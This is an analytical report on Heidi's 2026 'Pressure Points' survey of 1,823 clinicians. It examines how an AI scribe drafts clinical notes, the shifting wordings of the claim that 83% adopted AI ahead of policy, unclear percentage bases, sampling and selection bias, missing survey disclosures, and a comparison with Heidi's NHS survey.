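# Heidi's Pressure Points 2026 survey and the claim that 83% of clinicians adopted AI ahead of policy

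## The survey, the company behind it and how an AI scribe works

*Pressure points* is a survey report on how doctors, nurses and other clinicians use artificial intelligence at work. Heidi, formerly Heidi Health, a Melbourne company that sells AI note-taking software to clinicians, surveyed 1,823 of them in 25 countries and published the report in July 2026. Pennic (2026), in *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption*, reported the headline finding on the trade site HIT Consultant: 83% had begun using AI in daily practice before their employers set up formal governance or recommended particular tools. Pennic attributed this to an "overwhelming documentation crisis" that took up clinicians' evenings and sped up burnout, the work-related state of exhaustion, detachment and reduced sense of accomplishment.

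The claim needs examination because Heidi, which collected the answers, sells the kind of product they describe and has worded the 83% figure in ways that don't all mean the same thing. A hospital manager or regulator would also act on the figure differently depending on whether it holds for clinicians in general or only for the people who answered.

### What Heidi published

Heidi ran the survey in May 2026 and announced the results in two releases, both titled *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis*. The shorter one (Heidi, 2026) went out through a press release service on 16 July. The longer one (Firmin-Guion, 2026), on the company's own site, is dated 15 July and carries the name of Heidi's media contact. It adds that the respondents included physicians and other healthcare professionals across a range of specialties, and that the questions covered five themes: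 administrative burden, AI adoption, trust, governance and workforce sustainability. Its note on method is two sentences long. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Australian clinicians use AI to cut paperwork load*, Australians made up 772 of the 1,823 respondents, or 42% of a sample described as global.

The main results are these:

| Result | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Documentation is the heaviest administrative task | 88% |
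| Use AI daily or several times a week | 86% |
| Use of AI has grown in the past twelve months | 86% |
| Have never used AI | under 2% |
| AI is a consistent part of how they work | 57% |
| Use AI without guidance from their employer, a formal policy or a recommended tool | 83% |
| AI helps them sustain a longer, more manageable career | 73% |

*Pressure points* (Firmin-Guion, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the figures on growth and on clinicians who have never used AI. Both July announcements give the others. All the figures come from clinicians' own accounts of what they do and think, not from software logs or timed paperwork.

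The table also shows that the adoption rate depends heavily on what counts as adoption. If the same respondents answered the questions on frequency and routine, at least 29% of them used AI several times a week or more but did not call it a consistent part of their work. Every row refers to AI in general, so a doctor who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and a doctor whose software drafts every note could both count as daily users. A subheading in Pennic's article describes the 83% as clinicians who had adopted "ambient documentation", meaning software that listens to consultations and writes them up, but Heidi's own sentence about the 83% refers only to AI.

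The published results also show that 62% of clinicians with 21 or more years in practice used AI daily, compared with 51% of those with five years or less. These figures measure how often clinicians used AI in May 2026, not when they started, so they do not show that AI caught on first among those who had spent the most hours on paperwork over the years, as Firmin-Guion concludes. Years in practice is also a loose proxy for hours spent on paperwork, since senior clinicians differ from junior ones in many other ways, including how freely they can choose their tools.

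The report also covers clinicians' worries about errors and their impressions of how patients feel about AI. A second Heidi survey has a nearly identical title. *UK Pressure points* (Firmin-Guion, 2026) presented that survey in August. It covered healthcare professionals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), and the table does not include its figures.

### How an AI scribe turns speech into a note

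Heidi's main product is an AI scribe, which is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check. Vendors often call this "ambient AI" because the software runs in the background while the clinician and patient talk. The NHS calls it ambient voice technology. NHS England's *Midlands leads the way on ambient voice technology* (2026) describes how generative AI converts the recorded speech into structured notes and letters, which a clinician reviews before anyone acts on them.

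A 52-year-old woman sees her general practitioner (GP) about her left knee. The GP asks whether the software can listen, she agrees, and the GP starts the recording on a desktop computer. She says the knee has hurt for three weeks, since she dug over the vegetable bed. It doesn't lock, and ibuprofen helps a little. Her sister is visiting from Leeds, so she has been on her feet more than usual. The GP bends the knee and says aloud that it is slightly swollen on the inner side and has its full range of movement.

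The GP makes that last remark partly so that the scribe can record it, because a scribe that works from sound has no access to what the GP sees or feels. In Heidi's *American Psychiatric Association (APA) Question Responses* (2025), a set of answers to a questionnaire for scribe vendors that the association published without verifying, the company wrote that its software could not capture tone of voice, facial expressions or fidgeting. The clinician has to say such things aloud or type them in. This is a small nuisance when examining a knee, but a larger gap in a psychiatric assessment, where a patient's manner may matter as much as the words.

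Next, a speech-to-text model converts the recording into a transcript. Engineers usually judge such models by their word error rate, which is the number of words the model gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Heidi put its model's median rate at 11% in July 2025. In a ten-minute consultation of 1,500 words, that would be about 165 errors. Most would be harmless, such as a missing "the" or a garbled greeting. But one could turn "it doesn't lock" into "it does lock". Locking can be a sign of torn cartilage, so this error could change what the GP does next.

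A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions, then drafts the note. It uses the transcript, a template that sets the headings and style, and any background the clinician has added, such as an earlier letter. For the knee consultation, it might leave out the sister from Leeds and write that the patient has a three-week history of left knee pain after gardening, with locking and partial relief from ibuprofen, and that examination showed mild swelling on the inner side with a full range of movement.

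Up to this point, the software's output is meant to reproduce what people said. Now the software selects, condenses and rephrases, which makes the note useful because colleagues can read it more quickly than a 1,500-word transcript. This step can also introduce a different kind of mistake. For example, the draft might include "no previous injury" because notes about knees often do, even though neither the GP nor the patient mentioned previous injuries. A statement that nothing in the consultation supports is known as a hallucination.

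The GP now reads the draft, corrects the sentence about locking and deletes the one about previous injury. At a Walsall practice that NHS England describes, the doctors ask for consent at the start of the appointment and are responsible for checking the notes at the end. The time saved is the time the GP would have spent typing, minus the time spent reading and correcting the draft, so whether a scribe saves time depends largely on how long the checking takes. A GP who only skims the draft saves more time but lets more errors into the record.

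Finally, the approved note goes into the patient's electronic record. Some record systems have a scribe built in, and Heidi also offers a browser extension for web-based systems that don't. The scribe can also use the transcript to draft other documents, such as a referral letter to a physiotherapist. Heidi said in 2025 that it stored no audio by default and kept transcripts only until the clinician had reviewed and exported the note, after which the user could delete them or let them expire.

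### From a chatbot for students to hospital contracts

Thomas Kelly, a doctor who had trained in vascular surgery, founded Heidi in Melbourne with Yu Liu and Waleed Mussa. Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout* reports that Kelly and Liu's first product was not a scribe but a chatbot on which medical students could practise consultations. There was little demand for it, and they moved on to a platform for general practitioners with telehealth, bookings and prescriptions. The company was previously called Oscer, according to *Heidi Health*, a profile by Blackbird, the Australian venture capital firm that has backed the company since 2021.

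Heidi launched the scribe in February 2024, and its use grew quickly. By Heidi's count, clinicians were using it in more than a million consultations a week by March 2025. The company reported about two million a week that October, and about 2.7 million patient interactions a week when it released the survey. These figures measure consultations, so they don't show how many clinicians use the product.

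Heidi's pricing bears on the 83% figure because it let doctors start using the product without asking a manager for money. In 2025 the company offered a free version with unlimited notes on preset templates, and paid versions at $66 to $100 a month with extras such as custom templates. Blackbird presents this as a strength, saying the momentum has come from frontline doctors who championed the product inside their organisations, not from "top-down sales". For employers, the same pattern can mean that staff use a tool before anyone has approved it. Heidi's product spreads partly through use ahead of policy, so a survey that reached many Heidi users would tend to find a lot of it.

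Heidi has since won larger contracts. *Heidi Secures $340M to Transition from Clinical Documentation to Supervised Agentic Execution* (Pennic, 2026) lists Beth Israel Lahey Health in Massachusetts, the Royal Children's Hospital in Melbourne and every emergency department in New Zealand among the company's customers. Canada is Heidi's second-largest market after Australia, according to *Heidi invests nearly $26 million to establish Toronto as North American headquarters* (Nichols, 2026). The company has also added a tool that answers clinical questions from published research, a wearable microphone and dictation software.

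The contract with the widest reach is in the English Midlands. Two NHS hospital organisations ran a competition on behalf of the region, and the Dudley Group NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS launches largest ever procurement of AI clinical documentation* names Heidi as the sole supplier, while NHS England calls it a "preferred provider". The arrangement covers 1,239 GP practices and more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 hospital and community trusts. These organisations may buy through it without running their own competitions, but the figures do not measure current use. The first three trusts went live in May 2026, the month of the survey. Will Goodwin, a regional director at NHS England, said that the region had done the "heavy lifting" on compliance centrally so that individual practices would not have to repeat it.

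In September 2026 Heidi announced $340 million in new funding. Only $100 million of that was equity. Blackbird led the equity round, which valued the company at $900 million, almost double its valuation a year earlier. According to Dina (2026), in *Heidi raises $340m at a $900m valuation*, the other $240 million comes from a fund run by the investment firm General Catalyst and works much like a loan. The fund pays for sales and marketing and receives no shares. It gets its money back plus a capped share of the revenue that the spending brings in. Heidi's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, had risen from $1 million to $50 million in the two years to April 2026.

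Six days after the funding news, the company unveiled Heidi II, which carries out tasks as well as writing notes. According to the launch announcement (Heidi, 2026), the scribe was already picking out around 10 million follow-up tasks a week from consultations and handing them back to clinicians. In the new version, a clinician can ask for work in plain language, and an agent (a program that plans and performs a series of steps) does it and returns the result for review. It can prepare the charts for a full day's patients, or search a practice's list for people due a blood test or an immunisation. Heidi says clinical judgement stays with the clinician, but how much the agent must submit for approval depends on the workflow and on settings the clinician or organisation chooses.

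This goes further than the company once expected. Kelly had earlier told the Australian medical news outlet AusDoc, in *Diagnosis, data and the doctor who raised millions from investors*, that Heidi would almost certainly not expand into writing treatment plans or helping with diagnosis, though he added that he "never says never". Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026) describes the coming product as suggesting clinical decisions, and quotes the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, which warned that agents would do things their developers had neither expected nor tested. The survey's respondents answered four months before Heidi II appeared, so their views on safety and usefulness concern an earlier generation of tools.

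### What Heidi stands to gain

Heidi earns money when clinicians and their employers pay for AI tools, and the survey supports the case for paying. In both July announcements, Heidi says the report "lands alongside" a new global brand campaign called "Relief, on repeat", which shares its message. In *Introducing*, the Heidi post that launched the campaign, Kelly starts from the World Health Organization's projection of a shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030 and argues that health systems must give their existing staff more time. Heidi cites the same projection in the survey announcements. Kelly then presents Heidi as the way to give staff that time, citing a company figure of 59 minutes recovered per clinician per day.

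The 83% figure supports that argument because it describes use without guidance. This suggests that a hospital already carries a risk it ought to bring under control, and one way to do that is to buy an approved tool for everyone. High use alone would suggest that staff are managing well enough with what they have. The download page for the full report, Heidi's *Pressure Points*, introduces the results as a "governance gap that needs to be closed". In a campaign post, Kelly makes the commercial link openly, telling health system leaders that the product also closes the compliance gaps that arise when clinicians work around broken systems. Pennic's July article also ended with advice to replace "fragmented shadow tools" with secure enterprise platforms.

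Heidi's *NHS launches largest ever AI clinical documentation procurement covering 70,000 Midlands clinicians* (2026) is dated 15 July, as is the longer survey announcement. The company therefore publicised a shortage of guidance from employers on the same day as a contract under which employers supply Heidi's own product as an approved tool.

The figures may still be accurate. Companies often survey their markets, and one with customers in many countries can reach clinicians whom an academic team would struggle to find. But the clinicians a scribe company can most easily contact are those who already use its scribe, which is a reason for caution. Heidi was also free to choose the questions and the headline results, and it had little reason to favour dull results over striking ones.

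## What the 83% figure counts

Heidi has put the 83% figure on at least six web pages since July 2026, and the wording changes from page to page, and even between the top and the body of a single announcement. Journalists then added versions of their own. Four wordings show how far apart they are:

| Where the wording appears | What 83% of clinicians are supposed to have in common | Kind of claim |
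|---|---|---|
| Heidi, opening line of the shorter announcement | "adopted AI while workplace guidance and governance frameworks were still being developed" | Adoption during a certain period |
| Heidi, further down the same announcement | Using AI "without guidance from their employer, a formal policy or a recommended tool" | Something missing now |
| Firmin-Guion, summary of the report | "navigating AI in their practice alone" | Working without help now |
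| Pennic, trade press article | Began "before their employers established formal governance frameworks" | An order of events |

Fewer than 2% of respondents had never used AI, so 83% can't be the adoption rate, although someone who saw only the opening line would probably read it that way. It doesn't match the stricter measures of use either, since 86% used AI daily or several times a week and 57% called it a consistent part of their work.

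The 83% covers more than note-taking. According to Healthcare Brew's *Clinicians are using AI without guidance. What are the risks?*, respondents used scribes, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and medical reference tools such as UpToDate and OpenEvidence. Heidi's blog post of 23 July, *How health leaders and clinicians can align on AI priorities* (2026), put the share of clinicians who had adopted AI scribes at 70%, whereas Pennic's heading gives 83% for "ambient documentation".

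The opening line can still be true if it describes clinicians who use AI and who started using it while guidance was missing. But nearly every respondent has used AI, so almost all of the difference between the 83% and the other 17% has to do with guidance.

The phrase about frameworks "still being developed" goes further, because it implies that employers were writing rules. A nurse can report that nobody has given her any guidance, but she is poorly placed to know whether a committee is drafting some, and some employers presumably have no plans to. It is also unclear whose frameworks Heidi means. Yass Omar, the company's head of legal and regulatory affairs, comments in both July announcements on regulation that has yet to catch up, which is mostly a matter for governments. A hospital can have a clear AI policy while national law is unsettled, or lack one where the law is settled.

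### Lacking guidance and starting before it

Pennic's version depends on whether clinicians began using AI before their employer's guidance arrived. The survey ran only once, in May 2026, but it could still provide evidence of this if it asked clinicians to recall both dates, or simply which came first. Nothing Heidi has published about the survey mentions such a question. Its note on method lists governance as a topic but gives no further detail.

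There is still a reasonable argument for Pennic's reading. If a doctor uses AI today and her employer has never issued guidance, she did start before the guidance, though in the slightly trivial sense that there is none yet. So a finding about what clinicians lack now carries some information about whether adoption came before policy.

Clinicians who lack a recommendation from their employer now are not the same group as those who started using AI before their employer recommended anything. Suppose a hospital doctor had been drafting letters with a chatbot since 2024, and her employer gave her an approved tool early in 2026. She started before any recommendation, but she has one now. Another doctor might have first used AI at a hospital with a policy and then moved to a clinic without one. He lacks guidance now, though he had it when he started.

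Cases like hers are probably more common than cases like his, since employers have been adding rules and tools, and few have probably withdrawn them. If so, and if 83% lacked guidance in May 2026, the share who started before any guidance existed should be higher than 83%, because it would also include everyone whose employer had since introduced guidance. Pennic's version could therefore be too low as easily as too high. The same number could probably be right for both claims only if hardly any employers had done so.

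The difference matters to a hospital manager because someone still needs to write guidance if most clinicians lack it now, but that work may already be finished if most of them only started using AI before the guidance existed.

In the shorter announcement, Heidi also says that clinicians are adopting AI faster than health systems can establish governance. The survey gives some evidence about the pace of adoption, since 86% of respondents said their use had grown over the past year, but Heidi has published no result on how quickly employers were producing guidance.

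In its blog post of 23 July, Heidi asks why 83% of clinicians work without guidance, and answers that they can benefit from AI without software that connects to the patient record system. This might explain why a doctor picks a simple app over the hospital's preferred product, but not why her employer has no policy, since doctors don't usually make that decision.

### 83% of whom

The meaning of the 83% figure depends on which group of clinicians it is a percentage of. In the longer announcement, Heidi writes that 57% of clinicians call AI a consistent part of how they work, and then that 83% "are doing so" without guidance. Read strictly, "doing so" refers to the 57%, so the finding would cover 83% of that group, or about 47% of the sample. Healthcare Brew instead applies the 83% to the 86% who use AI daily or regularly, which gives about 71% of the sample.

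| Base | Clinicians in the base | Of whom without guidance | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 1,823 | about 1,510 | 83% |
| Those who use AI daily or several times a week | about 1,570 | about 1,300 | 71% |
| Those for whom AI is a consistent part of work | about 1,040 | about 860 | 47% |

The summary page supports the first row. Firmin-Guion lists the result there as a separate item, 83% "of clinicians", and doesn't mention the 57% figure. The same is true of the page that offers the full report as a download. Heidi (2026) used the same base on 21 July, when it announced that it was joining an AI governance project run by the Digital Medicine Society, an American non-profit. Two days later, in the blog post, it gave the figure as 83% of clinicians "globally". The shorter announcement also fits the first row, because it describes the 83% as "using it", and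 "it" can only be AI.

Staff at Heidi probably copied the number from one page to the next, so these pages don't independently confirm it. Still, if the true base were the 57%, Heidi would have made the same mistake on every page except the one with the loose "doing so", and a grammatical slip in that one sentence seems more likely.

Even the first row leaves the base slightly uncertain. People who have never used AI can't be using it without guidance, so Heidi may have left them out of the base. That would lower the share of the whole sample by less than two percentage points. Some respondents may also have skipped the question. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 American physicians, states that it included some partly completed questionnaires and that each percentage refers to the people who answered that question.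 Heidi's published note on method includes no such statement.

The choice between the first two rows matters less than it seems. If 83% of all respondents worked without guidance and 86% used AI at least several times a week, the two groups add up to 169% of the sample, so at least 69% of respondents, and at most 83%, used AI frequently and without guidance. Healthcare Brew's reading gives 71%, which falls inside that range.

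On the 47% reading, at least 47% of the whole sample would have lacked guidance. The true share could be far higher, because most of the other 53% would be people who used AI less consistently and whose answers about guidance Heidi had not reported.

### All three or any one

The longer wording lists three things that clinicians might lack: guidance from an employer, a formal policy and a recommended tool. In ordinary English, "without A, B or C" means having none of them, so the natural reading is that the 83% lack all three. Heidi also uses "without any guidance" on the download page and "entirely without guidance" in the blog post, which supports this reading.

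But the natural reading of a press release is weak evidence of how a figure was calculated. If the questionnaire asked about the three things separately and Heidi counted everyone who answered no to at least one, a hurried writer could easily have described the result in the same words. The two methods can give very different totals, as an example with four invented clinicians shows.

A hospital nurse began using a chatbot in 2025 to simplify the wording of discharge leaflets. Her hospital has issued nothing about AI. A pharmacist at another hospital began looking up drug interactions with an AI search tool in 2025, a year after his employer published an AI policy that recommends no particular tool. A GP employed by a large practice has drafted letters with a chatbot since 2024. The practice bought an AI scribe in 2025 and told its doctors to use it, but has not written a policy. A self-employed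 psychiatrist works alone and pays for an AI scribe she chose herself.

| Clinician | Lacks all three | Lacks at least one | Began before the employer gave any guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, whose hospital has issued nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pharmacist with a policy but no recommended tool | No | Yes | No |
| GP with a recommended tool but no policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-employed psychiatrist | Yes, if she counts at all | Yes, if she counts at all | Does not apply |

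Two of the four work without guidance on the strict reading, and all four do on the loose one, including a GP whose practice has bought her a tool and told her to use it. The last column shows that a different pair, the nurse and the GP, started early, so a count of people who lack guidance can't be used as a count of people who started early.

The psychiatrist is hard to classify. On a literal reading, she lacks everything on the list because she has no employer to give her guidance, set a policy or recommend a tool, yet no organisation has neglected her. If she wrote rules for her own practice, she might even say that she has a formal policy, because Heidi's phrase ties only the guidance to an employer. A careful questionnaire would let her tick "does not apply" and exclude her from the percentage.

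Doctors in roughly her position are not rare. In the American Medical Association survey, 23% of respondents owned their practice in full or in part. That figure describes American physicians and may not apply to Heidi's respondents, but suppose 23% of Heidi's sample had no employer and all of them were counted in the 83%. The remaining 60 percentage points would come from the 77% who did have an employer. About 78% of employed clinicians would then lack guidance, which is only modestly below 83%.

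Clinicians can only report the guidance they know about, and the effect of this on the 83% figure is harder to estimate. *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, from Wolters Kluwer, the health information company that publishes UpToDate, found that just 27% of doctors and nurses knew how their workplaces were addressing AI governance, up from 21% in 2025. The remaining 73% must include both people whose employers had done nothing and people whose employers had published a policy they never saw. Unless Heidi offered "don't know" as an answer, its 83% probably includes both groups too. A manager would need to write a policy for the first group but could send the existing one to the second.

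### The missing question

The exact wording of the survey question would settle most of the uncertainty about what the 83% figure counts, but Heidi has not openly published the questionnaire. It offers the full report only through a download page.

The closest thing to evidence comes from the NHS survey that the polling company Censuswide ran for Heidi, which found a comparable figure of 65%. Lagonsin (2026), in *Nine in 10 NHS staff use AI in their work, survey says*, reports that these respondents had "largely" relied on their own initiative with AI, and not on guidance at work. This describes how clinicians worked out their use of AI, and their workplaces may still have had a policy that they never consulted.

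The wording then shifted in the same way as it had in July. In the summary of the NHS survey, Firmin-Guion gives the 65% figure, then says in a separate sentence that the workforce had moved "ahead of formal workplace guidance". *Survey* (Robinson, 2026), which reported the result for the trade site Healthcare Digital, combines the two sentences and so turns a statement about initiative into one about timing, with 65% navigating the technology ahead of guidance.

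The global questionnaire may have contained a similar item. It might have asked clinicians what had guided their use of AI and offered four answers: employer guidance, a formal policy, a recommended tool, or "I have worked it out alone". This is a guess, but it would explain the odd three-part list in the announcements and the word "alone" in the summary. If respondents could choose only one answer, the invented pharmacist would be in the 83% if he felt he had mostly taught himself, whether or not his employer had a policy. The figure would then measure self-reliance more than a lack of rules. The gap between 83% worldwide and 65% in the NHS could also come partly from the word "largely", or from another difference between the two questions.

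Heidi could make the survey clearer by asking clinicians whether they have an employer and, if so, whether that employer provides each of the three things, with "don't know" as an option. To support the claim that clinicians adopted AI ahead of policy, Heidi would also need to ask whether any of the three existed when they first used AI. Mitchell reports that 85% of the Australian respondents had no "formal guidance", and one more question could show whether they had informal advice from a colleague or no advice at all.

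Until Heidi publishes its wording, the safest summary is that in May 2026, 83% of the clinicians who answered its survey (apparently out of all 1,823) reported using AI at work without employer guidance, a formal policy or a recommended tool.

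## Who answered, and whom they can speak for

Heidi and the journalists who covered its survey mostly present the results as facts about clinicians in general. Firmin-Guion writes of "83% of clinicians", and Pennic applies the figure for frequent use to the "global clinical workforce". Whether the 1,823 respondents represent the world's tens of millions of doctors, nurses and other clinicians depends on who they were and how Heidi found them.

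### A global sample that is 42% Australian

Australia has roughly 0.3% of the world's population, but 772 of the respondents were Australian. The other 24 countries had 1,051 respondents between them, or about 44 each on average. Pollsters often correct this kind of imbalance by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that each country has its proper share of the total. Heidi doesn't mention any weighting in its announcements.

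For the 83% figure, the imbalance turns out to matter little. Mitchell reports that 85% of the Australians used AI without formal guidance, which is about 656 people. About 1,513 people make up 83% of the whole sample, so some 857 of the 1,051 respondents elsewhere also lacked guidance, or about 82%. Leaving Australia out altogether would lower the headline by one point. The same subtraction works for other results:

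| Finding | Australians | Whole sample | Everyone else (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation is the heaviest administrative task | 92% | 88% | about 85% |
| Use AI daily or several times a week | 86% | 86% | about 86% |
| AI is a consistent part of how they work | 57% | 57% | about 57% |
| Use AI without guidance | 85% | 83% | about 82% |
| AI helps them sustain a longer career | 74% | 73% | about 72% |
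| Say their patients are open to AI | 77% | 75% | about 74% |

The last column could be off by about a point because the published figures are rounded. Australians and the other respondents gave nearly the same answers except in the first row.

The matching rates of 86% in Australia and 86% across two dozen other countries may mean that the findings hold everywhere, and Firmin-Guion calls the documentation problem "universal". But the use of AI at work tends to differ between countries. In a 2025 survey of clinicians by the publisher Elsevier, which HIT Consultant summarised, 34% of those in Britain used AI for work, below the average for all countries. Heidi's rates could also match because it reached the same sort of person everywhere. Doctors in Brisbane and Toronto who both use an AI scribe may have more in common with each other than with colleagues in their own workplaces who don't.

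Heidi's claim that the burden is consistent across "every geography" also relies on small samples. At least one of the 24 other countries must have supplied 43 respondents or fewer. Even if Heidi had picked those 43 at random, the 88% figure for documentation would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in that country.

### An invitation on Heidi's own website

At the end of May 2026, Heidi used a banner on its website to ask clinicians to "help us shape the future of healthcare" by taking a survey. The invitation page, *The future of healthcare needs your voice*, promised a "landmark public report" on what clinicians need from AI and asked for ten minutes of their time. Just below, Heidi advertised its scribe with a button labelled "Get Heidi free". The same invitation, titled *Clinicians*, was on Heidi's Hong Kong site on 23 June. Heidi dates the survey to May, so either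 nobody had taken the page down or Heidi was still collecting answers.

The invitation was almost certainly for the global survey. The invitation's web address contains the phrase "voice of the clinician", which Firmin-Guion also uses as a label on the download page for the finished report.

Heidi has not said whether the respondents were its customers, or whether the website was the only route to the survey. The company may also have emailed its users, asked professional bodies to pass on the link or paid a research firm for respondents. The 42% Australian share hints that Heidi used its own channels, because Australia is its biggest market and a research firm asked for a global sample would be unlikely to draw so much of it from one mid-sized country. But an Australian company might equally have had the most success getting Australian medical colleges to share the link.

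An open invitation on an AI company's site would over-represent AI users even if Heidi had no customers. A clinician had to visit the site, notice the banner and think the subject worth ten minutes. A physiotherapist who has never tried AI and doesn't plan to probably wouldn't visit the site, while a GP who logs in every morning to write her notes could see the banner twenty times in a month.

Heidi did not specify on the invitation page whether vets or students counted as clinicians, so it is not entirely clear who was allowed to answer. Heidi also markets its scribe to vets, and the page included the logos of two veterinary businesses, AEA Vets and Greencross Vets.

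### What survey researchers are expected to disclose

A common standard for survey reporting is *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters and survey researchers. AAPOR expects everyone who conducts surveys to follow the code, including non-members, but it can't compel a software company to do so. Its checklist, *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), lists twelve items that researchers should publish with their results.

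| AAPOR item | What Heidi's July announcements give |
|---|---|
| Type of research | A survey |
| Sponsor and researcher | Heidi, apparently as both |
| Exact questions and answer options | Nothing |
| Population | Physicians and other healthcare professionals in 25 countries, with no list of countries or rule on who qualified |
| Recruitment, quotas and rewards for taking part | Nothing |
| Mode and languages | Nothing |
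| Dates | May 2026 |
| Number of responses and their precision | 1,823, with no statement on precision |
| Weighting | Nothing |
| Checks on data quality | Nothing |
| Limitations | Nothing |
| Use of AI in collecting or processing answers | Nothing |

Heidi gives two items in full, three in part and seven not at all, although the last of those seven applies only if it used AI in the research. The full report may fill some gaps, but Heidi offers it as a separate download, and AAPOR asks researchers to make the information easy to find without sending readers through several links.

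The most serious omission is how Heidi recruited respondents. Under the code, it would have to state whether it drew a probability sample, in which every member of a known list has a known chance of selection, or relied on volunteers. It would also have to describe the websites or lists it used and any payment to respondents. The next most serious omission is how Heidi checked the quality of responses, because anyone can open a link on a public website, including people who aren't clinicians and people who have already answered. Heidi may well have screened them out, but it hasn't described how.

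Other organisations with an interest in their results publish more about their surveys. The American Medical Association gave the exact dates of its 2026 survey, a profile of the respondents by region, specialty and type of practice, and a page on methods. Philips, which sells medical equipment, included an appendix on methods in its *Future Health Index 2026* (2026).

AAPOR also says researchers should generalise to a wider population only as far as their sampling allows. Under that rule, the survey supports a claim about "83% of clinicians who answered" but not "83% of clinicians globally". Pennic strays further from the data by writing that 75% of patients reported being comfortable with AI in their care, when Heidi had asked clinicians what they thought their patients felt.

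### Chance errors and selection bias

Two kinds of error can make a survey result differ from the truth about a population. One is sampling error, which comes from chance. Even if Heidi had drawn 1,823 clinicians at random from a complete list of the world's clinicians, and all of them had answered, the sample would still have included slightly too many of some kinds of clinician. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *s* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is about 1.7 percentage points when *s* = 0.83 and *n* = 1,823. The gap between Australians and everyone else on guidance, about 3.5 points, is only just large enough to rule out chance as its cause, and it could be smaller before rounding.

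A survey's margin of error doesn't account for selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ systematically from those the survey is meant to describe. AAPOR therefore tells researchers who survey volunteers not to publish a margin of error unless they explain the statistical model behind it. To its credit, Heidi doesn't give one in its announcements.

More respondents reduce sampling error but not selection bias. With ten times as many volunteers from the same website, the formula would give a margin of about half a point, but the sample would still lean towards that website's visitors. The survey's size is therefore weak evidence that its results are representative, though Becker's Healthcare advertised a conference session on them as *Get First Insights from Largest Clinician Survey on AI* (2026). That title is also inaccurate. Elsevier's 2025 survey had 2,206 respondents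 in 109 countries, and Philips calls its own survey of more than 2,000 health professionals the largest of its kind.

A short formula gives a sense of how large selection bias can be. Suppose that a share *p* of all clinicians use AI, and that users are *k* times as likely to answer the survey as non-users. If a fraction *r* of the non-users answer, then a fraction *kr* of the users do. Users who answer make up *krp* of all clinicians, and non-users who answer make up *r*(1 − *p*). Dividing the first by the sum of the two cancels *r* and leaves the share of respondents who use AI:

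*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If 6,000 of 10,000 clinicians use AI, *p* is 60%. If 10% of users and 2% of non-users answer the survey, *k* is 5. The survey then collects 600 answers from users and 80 from non-users, so users make up 88% of respondents. That is 28 points too high, even though everyone answered truthfully and the answers were counted correctly.

| True share who use AI | Survey result if *k* = 1 | If *k* = 2 | If *k* = 5 | If *k* = 10 |
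|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

The formula can also be used to calculate the true share from the survey result. Heidi found that 86% of respondents used AI daily or several times a week. If these frequent users were twice as likely to answer as other clinicians, the true share would be 75%. If they were five times as likely, it would be 55%, and at ten times it would be 38%. Without information on *k*, the 86% is compatible with all of these.

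The effect on the 83% figure is more complicated because that figure counts clinicians who both use AI and lack guidance. At least 98% of respondents had used AI, so if the 83% is a share of everyone who answered, about 85% of the users lacked guidance. If only 60% of clinicians in general used AI, and 85% of them also lacked guidance, the share of all clinicians using AI without guidance would be 51% rather than 83%.

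A second bias could come from which users chose to answer, and its direction is hard to guess. A GP on Heidi's free plan whose practice has no AI policy might see the banner and answer, but so might a doctor whose hospital bought Heidi and who therefore has a recommended tool. If clinicians without guidance were twice as likely to answer as those with it, a true figure of 71% would appear as 83%. If they were half as likely, the true figure would be 91%.

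### The NHS survey as a comparison

The best available comparison is Heidi's NHS survey. According to Lagonsin, it covered 1,000 healthcare professionals in primary, secondary and community care and excluded trainees. Heidi paid for both surveys and asked about many of the same subjects, but an outside company, Censuswide, ran the NHS survey.

Ten per cent of respondents had never used AI in a clinical setting, and one third used it often. The headline that nine in ten "now use" AI counts everyone who had ever done so, even if they had tried a chatbot only once. Respondents saw the most value in AI for general administration (75%), drafting referrals and letters (73%) and writing up notes (72%). Of those not using AI at the time, 18% gave unclear rules as the reason, and no other reason was more common.

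Four in five respondents said that their administrative work had grown, and three quarters regularly felt stretched beyond what they could manage in their working hours. On average, respondents reported 1.3 hours of administration on top of a full day of patient care. Documentation was the main pressure for 56% of respondents overall, and for 70% of allied health professionals, 63% of pharmacists and 61% of nurses. GPs were more likely to name referrals and letters (52%), and surgeons to name chasing test results (67%). But these groups may have been small. If there were 50 surgeons, their figure would have a margin of error of 13 points even in a random sample.

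| Subject | Global survey | NHS survey | Possible reasons for the gap besides recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used AI | over 98% | 90% | Country, or the NHS survey's limit to clinical settings |
| Use it frequently | 86%, daily or several times a week | one third, "often" | Wording and country |
| Change over the past year | 86% use it more | 94% use it more or the same amount | The two figures measure different things |
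| Guidance | 83% have no guidance, policy or recommended tool | 65% have relied largely on their own initiative | Wording, country and the share who use AI |
| Documentation | 88%, heaviest task | 56%, biggest pressure | The list of answers, and the mix of professions |
| AI helps sustain a longer career | 73% | 63% | The share who use AI |
| Patients are open to AI | 75% | 70% | Country and wording |

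The NHS figures are lower on every subject where the two surveys measured roughly the same thing. Chance can't explain most of these gaps. Random samples of this size would have margins of error of about two points for the NHS figure on ever having used AI and about three points for the NHS figure on initiative.

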